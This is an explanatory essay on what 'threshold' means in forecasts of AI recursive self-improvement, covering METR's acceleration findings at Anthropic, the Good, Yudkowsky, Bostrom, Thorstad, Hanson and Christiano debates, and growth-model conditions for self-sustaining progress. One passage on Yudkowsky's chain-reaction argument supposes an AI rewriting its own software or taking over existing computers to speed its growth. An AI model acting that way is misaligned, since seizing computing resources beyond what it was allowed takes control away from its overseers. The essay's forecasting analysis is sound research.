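# Thresholds and feasibility of AI self-improvement in timeline forecasts

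## What is claimed, and four meanings of "threshold"

Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems help make better AI systems. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design machines cleverer still. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a long survey of the vocabulary, begins with Good's argument. AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, and many forecasts of much stronger AI assume that at some point this help will become good enough to change the pace of the whole field. Forecasters call that point a threshold, but they use the word in at least four different senses.

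### How companies make a model, and where AI comes in

Leading AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text and then practise on tasks such as programming. Making a better one takes several kinds of work. Researchers propose an idea, such as a new network design or a different way of rewarding good answers. Engineers code it, and the team tests it, mostly on models much smaller than the one it plans to release. Other staff collect text and write practice tasks and programs to grade the model's attempts. Finally, the company combines the ideas that worked in one large training run.

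AI has entered these stages unevenly. It is most visible in coding. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Models also help with data. In *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Sunehag (2026) notes that they speed up the preparation of training tasks, and that some of the code that developers and AI agents now write together goes into the text that later models are trained on. People still direct the work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's recent acceleration comes largely from researchers who use models as assistants.

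A company can make a stronger model by using more computing power or by finding better methods. Methods are usually measured by their algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a company can match last year's model with a third of the training compute, its algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, based on the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

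Computing power ("compute") has three uses that matter here. Training compute goes into the final models. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas, and can be much larger than training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or as researchers inside the company. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding by models had risen 100-fold in six months.

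Capability has no natural unit, so forecasters rely on two imperfect measures. The research institute Epoch AI combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes time horizons. Its staff establish how long each of a set of tasks takes a skilled person, run the model on the same tasks, and work out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this puts tasks of a few seconds and tasks of many hours on one scale. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent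 success and 27 minutes at 80 percent. Such tests work less well on newer models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The claim

The claim is that once AI systems have taken a certain step, a given further gain in capability takes less time or effort than it did before. The comparison is meaningful only if the gain is of a fixed size, such as one more doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

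"Time or effort" covers two things that can move in opposite directions. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up on the calendar while each comparable improvement takes more total work, because more people and machines work in parallel and share what they find. The computation behind each improvement may also rise while the human labour falls. Faster progress is therefore little evidence that improvements have become easier.

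The claim also has a weak and a strong reading. If a doubling used to take twelve months and now takes six, and stays at six, the claim is true as worded, but the company has sped up only once. Forecasts of very rapid progress usually require the strong reading, in which each gain makes the next one easier. Sunehag uses this reading in his criterion. He counts a gain as recursive when a system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, and he speaks of recursive self-improvement only when such gains continue across a sequence of systems. Cunningham and colleagues describe an intermediate case, the growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows when a part of the research that AI does not speed up becomes the bottleneck.

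### Four things called a threshold

One candidate for S is a level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use "R&D automatability" for the point at which AI can, on its own and at equal cost, improve technology at least as much as human researchers can. They add that reaching this point does not imply automation, since companies may keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption. Most forecasters use "full automation of AI research" to mean the point at which AI could replace every human researcher at an AI company.

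A threshold can also be a share of the work, such as the fraction of code that AI writes or of tasks it completes. Although these shares are easy to count, they are hard to interpret. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher commenting on Anthropic's eightfold figure, observes that writing eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the new code is as good as the old, he infers that coding agents alone have given researchers an uplift of more than two, though some of his colleagues disagree. An uplift of two means that each researcher gets twice as much done with AI as without it.

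Other writers use "threshold" to refer to the strength of feedback, or how much a gain in capability adds to the next one. They place the threshold at self-sustaining acceleration, where AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a company crosses it when a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1 percent. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Full automation doesn't guarantee either outcome, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI researchers become better at finding them, or the company may hit a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits output however much it has of everything else.

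The remaining meaning is an observed rate of progress, such as twice the earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the prominent example. According to the conclusions quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this kind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July 2026 models had already crossed the early-warning line.

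The rate of AI progress does not show what caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past scores and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Such a method can speed up progress whether or not AI helped find it.

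An invented company illustrates the differences. Its staff and chips stay fixed, and each doubling of its algorithmic efficiency takes twelve months: six of coding, and six of choosing experiments and waiting for results. Real doublings may get harder over time, but the example holds their difficulty constant to keep the arithmetic simple. Management will treat any of four events as cause for concern: a model can do a researcher's whole job at a researcher's cost, AI completes 90 percent of the tasks, doublings keep getting quicker, or progress becomes twice as fast as it was originally.

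| What happens at the company | Length of the next three doublings | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes coding almost instant and helps with nothing else | 6, 6 and 6 months | Rate of progress |
| AI takes over nine tasks in ten, all of them quick chores | 11, 11 and 11 months | Share of work |
| A model could do the whole job, but the company does not use it | 12, 12 and 12 months | Capability |
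| AI helps a little with everything, and each new model helps more | 11, 10 and 9 months | Feedback |

The company with instant coding looks the most alarming, but a better model can't speed it up further because its coding already takes no time. The company whose doublings each take a month less than the last looks almost unchanged after a year, but it overtakes the other if that trend continues.

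These distinctions matter in real disputes. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In the table's terms, Anthropic had treated an uncrossed capability threshold as reassurance about the rate. In a second case, in autumn 2026, METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues, in a rough calibration from public data, estimated that the feedback was below the self-sustaining level, though rising. These findings are compatible because they concern different thresholds.

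### Competing definitions of recursive self-improvement

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" also has several meanings. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham sorted the definitions in use. They found that everyone agrees the term refers to feedback in which models' capabilities affect how models get better. The note lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the discussion forum LessWrong as applying it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous growth.

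Research papers are no more consistent. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 of them and complain that researchers use the same terms for very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to a system that conducts AI research.

By the loosest definition, AI self-improvement is already happening. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, defines it as "when AI systems help train their successors". The newsletter Hyperdimensional, by an OpenAI employee, calls this "weak recursion" and describes it as normal in the history of technology. Its examples are smiths using iron to make more iron and railways carrying the materials for new railways. It says that "strong recursion", in which a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor, has never occurred. Lambert's definition corresponds to the feedback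 threshold. Favaro and Clark's requires both that the capability threshold is reached and that a company has actually handed over the work.

Forecasters who agree about every fact and every likely development can still give different years for the start of recursive self-improvement, because they mean different things by the term. One might say it began some time ago, another 2028 and a third 2033, and the average of their answers would not be the date of any particular event. Two people may also both say 2028 and expect different things to happen that year. Zvi, for example, took METR's assessment as a sign that "full" recursive self-improvement might, on a naive extrapolation, be less than a year away, while Hyperdimensional took it as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of the strong kind. Much of that disagreement concerns what will happen next, but a reader who saw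 only the phrase "recursive self-improvement" could not tell how much. Cunningham and colleagues stopped using the term in a technical sense and write about self-sustaining acceleration instead.

### Why a timeline has two parts

A forecast based on a threshold has two parts, the date the threshold is reached and the time from then to much stronger systems. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, poses the second part as a conditional question: if AI matches top human researchers by 2027, does progress become more than three times as fast? A forecaster can think the condition is likely but the speedup is unlikely to follow, or the reverse.

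The two readings of the central claim give very different answers for the second part. If the stronger system is eight years beyond the threshold at the old pace, a single doubling of speed cuts the wait to four years. If instead the first year's worth of progress takes six months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before it, the wait is a little over two years. The difference grows with distance. For a system twenty years away at the old pace, the single speed-up gives ten years and the compounding one about two and a half. The compounding case never takes longer than two and a half years, however distant the goal. This is what growth theorists mean by infinite capability in finite time, though no real process would follow the series that far.

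Evidence for one part may do little to support the other. For example, a rising time horizon is evidence about when AI will be able to do a researcher's job, but it does not settle whether a thousand such researchers would have enough compute to test their ideas.

The parts also depend on each other. If AI already speeds up research before the threshold, the threshold comes sooner. At double speed, for example, four years of progress at the old pace would take two. A more demanding definition of the threshold, such as full autonomy, makes its date later and leaves less progress to be made afterwards.

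A forecaster who gives a date for "much stronger systems" also has to define that endpoint by specifying which capabilities will be stronger. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones.

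## Arguments for and against one decisive step

The debate over a decisive step in AI began long before anyone could measure how much AI contributes to research. Both sides accept that machines will be able to improve machines, but they disagree about how much each improvement adds to the next.

### Good's argument and the premise it lacks

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make.

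The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better at design, that successor designs one that is 5 percent better than itself, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on its predecessor, as Good expected, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. An explosion requires that the gains do not shrink like this, and that each one does not take much longer than the last.

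The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he argued that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that the proportion holds through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

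### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", put the starting point much lower than Good did. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes Yudkowsky's "seed AI" as a system that sets off an explosion once it can improve itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the question as one about returns on investment, asking how much additional intelligence an AI would gain, and could then reinvest, if it used its intelligence to get faster hardware or better algorithms.

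He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each pull the neutron level rose and then settled. Then Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches, and the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. This last pull was much like the earlier ones, but it raised k past 1, to 1.0006.

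The example also shows that crossing a threshold does not determine how fast growth will be afterward. The doubling took two minutes only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. With the same k and no delay, it would have taken a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky compares the case without a delay to an AI that can rewrite its own software or take over existing computers, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

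Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and the reactor example provides no estimate of k for AI. He expects a high value mostly because of evidence from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better minds did not become drastically harder to produce. People then invented farming, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could use its inventions to improve itself in these ways. The evolutionary evidence is indirect, since what was easy for natural selection may be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky grants that the difficulty of producing better minds could change differently for the two, but he thinks it unlikely that this difference would hide a late obstacle.

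He says he is uncertain where the threshold lies. He calls Good's condition far more than necessary, because natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight. His median guess is somewhere between an improved version of today's code-optimizing software and a very fast AI with the talents of the mathematician John von Neumann, running in many copies. He also allows that AI may be able to do little to improve itself until it matches human computer scientists, in which case people would have to develop it to that point. Full automation of AI research comes close to marking the decisive step only in that case.

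### Bostrom's ratio

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed to add one unit of intelligence. As the system improves, it supplies more of the effort itself, and after the point Bostrom calls the "crossover", it contributes more than everyone else combined.

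In the version of the model that Thorstad examines, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. One can reproduce these figures by measuring time from the crossover and assuming that outside effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months and that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. Doubling intelligence then makes each further unit half as hard to gain. Changing only the recalcitrance assumption, with the same starting speed, gives very different results.

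| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| rises in proportion | 15 months | about 2,100 years |

All three systems begin at the crossover. After three months their intelligence has grown by 28, 24 and 22 percent, differences too small for any existing test of AI to detect reliably. The argument depends almost entirely on the premise about recalcitrance, and early data would provide little evidence for or against that premise.

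Bostrom cited the history of computing as evidence of falling recalcitrance. He argued that if capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort, each unit of progress must be getting easier. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and chip makers stayed on schedule only by spending vastly more on research. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an essay on the same model, also attributes accelerating progress in such industries to growing effort. Thorstad is right about the history, which removes Bostrom's main evidence for the top row of the table. But the history of chips does not establish any of the other rows for AI software, which may behave differently.

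### Thorstad on diminishing returns

Thorstad argues that research gets harder over time because the easiest discoveries are made first, as when people fish in a pond without restocking it. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He rejects the suggestion that AI researchers would escape this pattern, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

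However, progress need not slow as problems get harder if research effort grows as fast as the difficulty, as it did at the chip makers. A company that can copy its AI researchers could expand its effort much faster than a chip maker can hire engineers. Thorstad notes that many defenders of an intelligence explosion build diminishing returns into their models. He disagrees with them about how steeply the difficulty rises compared with the quantity and quality of research labour, and his examples from other industries can't settle that for AI.

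He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The Elo scale is logarithmic, however, which weakens this evidence. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds, and whether returns appear to diminish depends partly on the scale used.

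His warning about extrapolation is harder to answer. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the accelerating growth of world population and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, even if AI progress is accelerating, we could not infer from that how long the acceleration will last.

### Many innovators and mediocre predecessors

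In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. Hanson argued that capability comes from many small innovations spread over many firms, which copy and buy what others invent. On this view, an AI as capable as a person would be one contributor among billions, and would gain far more from the rest of the economy than from working on itself.

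Hanson expected dramatic change but disputed that a single project would pull away from the rest. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year as AI labour became cheaper.

Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on how fast improvements spread compared with how fast the leader can reinvest them. Poor countries catch up with rich ones by importing knowledge, but chimpanzees never caught up with early humans because genetic improvements did not cross between the species. If AI projects keep their methods secret or build incompatible systems, and if returns are high enough, a seven-day lead could become decisive. He acknowledged that he had moved some way towards Hanson's view because open-source chess programs improved faster by sharing algorithms.

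Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be digital copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how the AI researcher Paul Christiano then took up the case for gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would be almost as useful, so it would already have transformed the world. Similarly, a mediocre self-improving AI would come before a great one and speed up AI research, so the great one would add little to an already fast pace.

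Christiano's argument assumes that a slightly worse system has slightly smaller effects, which can be false near a critical point. The reaction settles down in a reactor with k just below 1 but keeps growing in one with k just above 1, even though the two reactors are almost identical. The argument is strongest when each small improvement is useful on its own and competitors are looking for it. It is weaker for a capability that is worth little until its last component is in place.

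### The arithmetic of partial automation

AI can take over research gradually. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a scenario in which programming assistants do 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI, later systems do 5 or 50 percent, and an AI that can do any human task does all of it.

Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work, done one task after another. If AI instantly does the tasks that took a share f of those hours, 100 × (1 − f) hours remain, and the project runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. In the right-hand column below, AI does those tasks ten times as fast as before instead of instantly.

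| Share of research time automated | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

If automation advances by one percentage point a month, each month saves one more of the project's original 100 hours. After 50 months the project runs twice as fast as it did at the start, and after 90 months ten times as fast. Nine months later it runs a hundred times as fast. A chart of the speed would show modest gains for years and then rise almost vertically, even though automation advanced at the same rate throughout. The last tasks matter so much because they take up nearly all the remaining time. Cutting two remaining hours to one doubles the speed, just as cutting the original 100 to 50 did.

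Much of the sharp rise in speed near full automation comes from assuming that AI does its share of the work in no time. If AI instead works ten times as fast as people, going from 90 to 100 percent automation less than doubles the overall speed.

The formula for instantaneous AI also appears in reactor physics. A reactor with a steady outside source of neutrons and a k below 1 settles at 1/(1 − k) times the neutron level that the source alone would produce. If k passes 1, the reaction grows by itself, but the automated share cannot pass 100 percent. Once it reaches 100 percent, the speed-up stays constant until the AI researchers become better, faster or more numerous. Automating the last task can therefore produce a very large one-time speed-up without producing a self-sustaining one.

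Thorstad uses the same arithmetic as an objection. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process gets at most ten times faster, however fast the nine-tenths become. This limits the speedup without ruling it out, and the outcome depends on whether the last tenth, which may well be the hardest part, can be automated. Salvaggio points out that recent gains come largely from training on problems with automatically checkable answers, such as code and mathematics, and that ability in these areas does not imply the other abilities that self-improvement needs.

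All of this assumes that a project needs the same tasks in the same order after automation as before, but researchers can often rearrange them. Suppose AI has removed 90 of a project's 100 hours, and the remaining ten consist of two five-hour tests. If neither test depends on the other's result and the team has the equipment, it can run both at once and finish in five hours, for a speed-up of 20 instead of 10. The team can also finish in five hours if many quick automated checks can replace one of the tests. These changes bring gains earlier, so less of the total gain depends on automating the last tasks. Automation can also add tasks, which reduces the speed-up. If the tests run one after the other and someone must spend five hours checking the AI's work, the project takes 15 hours and the speed-up falls from 10 to 6.7.

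### Jumps in past technologies

If small improvements usually precede large ones, abrupt advances should be uncommon in the history of technology. The research group AI Impacts set out to count them in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020). For each suspected case, the group found historical measurements, extrapolated the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the advance had arrived. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The group called a discontinuity "large" if it was 100 years or more, and "robust" if they judged that the new point clearly broke from the earlier trend.

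Of 38 trends in about 21 areas, 12 (32 percent) contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. Ten events accounted for all of these discontinuities, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons. The two AI cases, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, showed no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. However, the trend before AlexNet covered only two years.

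AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound because its staff looked for trends likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumes that a third of those would also count as large and robust, which would make the share 8 percent.

Some of the jumps occurred when gradual progress reached a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aircraft had been getting faster for years but could not cross the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When it did, in 1919, the transatlantic speed record jumped because it reflected all those gains at once. Long-range missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, which Grace thinks an observer following rocket speeds could have predicted. These cases partly reconcile Christiano's view with those of his critics,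 since the components improved gradually but the result arrived suddenly. They also suggest that forecasters should track the separate skills that research requires as well as the overall pace of progress.

The study's 32 percent figure needs careful handling as a base rate because it includes jumps at any point in the period that the staff examined for each trend, and those periods ranged from a few years to several thousand. The average rate of large, robust discontinuities was 0.001 per trend per year, or about 1 percent per decade, which is more relevant to a ten-year forecast. Measuring jumps in years of progress also suits slow technologies better than fast ones. On an AI measure that doubles every year, a 100-year jump would mean a hundred doublings, a factor of about 10³⁰. A sudden thousandfold gain could matter enormously but would count as only a ten-year jump.

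The study is also mainly about jumps in level, while the claim about self-improvement concerns the rate of progress. It does record some changes of rate. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (conducts electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. But few if any of the technologies studied helped design their successors, and Yudkowsky argues for examining the mechanism of growth instead of reasoning from supposedly similar historical events. The record justifies a low starting probability for a sudden jump, but it provides very little evidence about how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress.

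### What each side expects to see first

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed their disagreement online in September 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises the two expectations. On the gradual view, investment and capability rise together, and by the time AI matches humans in general ability, the economy has already been growing extraordinarily fast for several years. On the other view, the arrival of such AI is an abrupt shift, so the years before it may look fairly normal.

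For AI research, the gradual view implies that the speed-up reaches 1.5x, then 2x, then 5x, with each stage lasting long enough for people to notice. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled while people still directed the work fits this view well, and counts against the idea that AI contributes almost nothing until the final step. It does not rule out a critical point further on, since the neutron level in Fermi's pile also rose before k reached 1.

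Hanson's position has a different test, which is whether the gap between competitors grows. If improvements spread easily, the second-best company should stay close behind the best one even as both speed up. The gap should widen if one project can reinvest its own discoveries faster than others can copy them.

An observer would need to know how much effort each gain took, as well as how quickly it came, to tell Thorstad's view from Bostrom's. Thorstad expects the effort per gain to keep rising, so faster progress requires many more AI researchers. Bostrom's explosive case requires the effort per gain to fall as the systems improve.

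## Growth models: when does improvement feed itself?

Bostrom and Thorstad disagreed about how quickly research gets harder compared with how quickly researchers improve. Growth economists have studied this balance for decades for human researchers, and their equations now underlie much of the formal work on AI that improves AI. The equations give an exact condition under which improvement feeds itself, but not the numbers that go into it.

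### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which the rate of new discoveries depends on how many researchers are working and on how much they have already discovered. Leaving out a constant, his equation is

rate of improvement = L^λ · A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the rate of improvement changes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. Jones allowed for lower values, because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate by only 41 percent.

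The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of A divides this rate by 2^β. With β = 0.8, for example, every doubling takes 74 percent longer than the one before.

Steady growth therefore requires a growing research staff, as it did at the chip makers. The growth rate stays constant when L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L. This ratio is called the return to research, r. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r is 1.25. A company that doubles its staff every twelve months can then double its algorithmic efficiency every 9.6 months, but its progress begins to slow if it stops hiring.

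### When the researchers are AI

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains how a small change to this model turns steady growth into explosive growth. Suppose AI can do all of the research and the company's stock of chips is fixed. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L now rises in proportion to A. This assumes that methods that reduce the compute needed to train models also reduce the compute needed to run them, by the same factor. Replacing L with A in the growth rate gives A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if r is greater than 1.

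The case of λ = 1 shows why. At r = 1.25, each doubling takes 1.74 times as much work as the last, but the company has twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it finishes in about 13 percent less time. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work, so the doubled workforce needs about 19 percent longer. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four take the following times.

| Return to research | Length of each doubling, in months | Time for all five |
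|---|---|---|
| r = 1.25 | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | 23 months |
| r = 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| r = 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12.0 | 44 months |

The fastest company completes two doublings in 11 months and the slowest in 13. Ten doublings, which multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, take the fastest just under three years and the slowest more than twelve. The slowest company has also automated all of its research, which helps it a great deal. Without the growing AI workforce, each of its doublings would take 2.38 times as long as the last.

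At r = 1.25, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 46 months. Growth theorists call the end of such a series a "singularity". According to Ord, defenders of these models claim only that the accelerating curve could describe a large part of the path before growth runs into some limit.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. With r = 1.25 again, but λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes only 7 percent less time than the last, and the infinite series of doublings lasts 90 months instead of 46. Cutting the first doubling from six months to three halves the length of every later doubling and of the whole series. How far the process goes depends on how long r stays above 1. If the best possible algorithms are only 32 times as efficient as today's, the accelerating company has at most five doublings left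 and will probably slow down before completing them.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden address both questions in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). According to Ord, their model combines human and AI labour, with AI's share of the work rising as AI becomes more efficient. This is more realistic than a sudden switch from people to AI, and it means some of the acceleration comes before full automation.

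Everything so far concerns efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord describes the model as a "labour explosion", in which a company gets more and more AI researchers of roughly the same quality. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because a company could also use its AI researchers to make their successors more intelligent.

### Adding up the feedback paths

Few companies will go straight from human researchers to AI researchers whose number grows in step with efficiency, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. Their diagram of AI development uses arrows to connect quantities such as algorithmic efficiency, AI capabilities and the flow of new improvements. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the quantity it points to when the quantity it starts from changes by 1 percent and everything else stays fixed. Multiplying the elasticities along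 a path from efficiency back to new improvements gives the strength of that path. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all such paths add up to more than 1.

Their basic diagram has two paths from past discoveries to new ones. On the direct path, past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, no matter who is looking. The strength of this path in Jones's equation is 1 − β. The other path runs through AI. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find further improvements.

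Suppose β is 0.8, so the direct path contributes 0.2. Suppose also that a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 2 percent, and that each 1 percent gain in capabilities raises the flow of improvements by 0.3 percent. The path through AI then contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the total is 0.8. Progress slows down unless the company adds people or chips. If models later become more useful to researchers, so that each 1 percent gain in capabilities raises the flow by 0.5 percent instead of 0.3, the total rises to 1.2 and progress accelerates.

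Capability has no natural unit, but this is less of a problem than it seems, because the product of these two invented numbers doesn't depend on the unit. If the unit were half as large, the 2 would become 4 and the 0.3 would become 0.15, and their product would still be 0.6.

Full automation with a growing AI workforce is a special case in which the path through AI has strength λ. The total is then 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 when λ > β, as before.

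With partial automation, r has to be higher. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition to multiply r by the percentage by which a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises total research effort, and the product must exceed 1. If AI accounts for 40 percent of that effort and its labour grows in proportion to efficiency, that percentage is 0.4, so r must exceed 2.5. If r were 1.25, AI's share would have to exceed 80 percent. Depending on r, a company could therefore cross the feedback threshold well before full automation, only at full automation, or never.

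The elasticities can also change as AI improves. A shortage of human judgement, computing power or data could make further gains in capability less useful for research, which would weaken the path through AI. A total above 1 therefore shows that progress is accelerating now, but not how long the acceleration will last.

### Narrow gains and growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities fits the same condition. Only narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, are part of the feedback loop, so efficiency can accelerate regardless of what happens to broad ones.

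Even when efficiency accelerates, broad capabilities accelerate only if they continue to benefit from better algorithms. Suppose the feedback total is 1.2, but with each 1 percent gain in efficiency, the benefit that broad capabilities get from a further 1 percent shrinks by 0.3 percent. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 gives 0.9, which is below 1, so growth in broad capabilities slows while efficiency still accelerates. The paper suggests a shortage of data as one possible reason for the shrinking benefit. AI might surpass people at optimizing code, where a computer can check every attempt, but still lack the training data for practical work in other fields.

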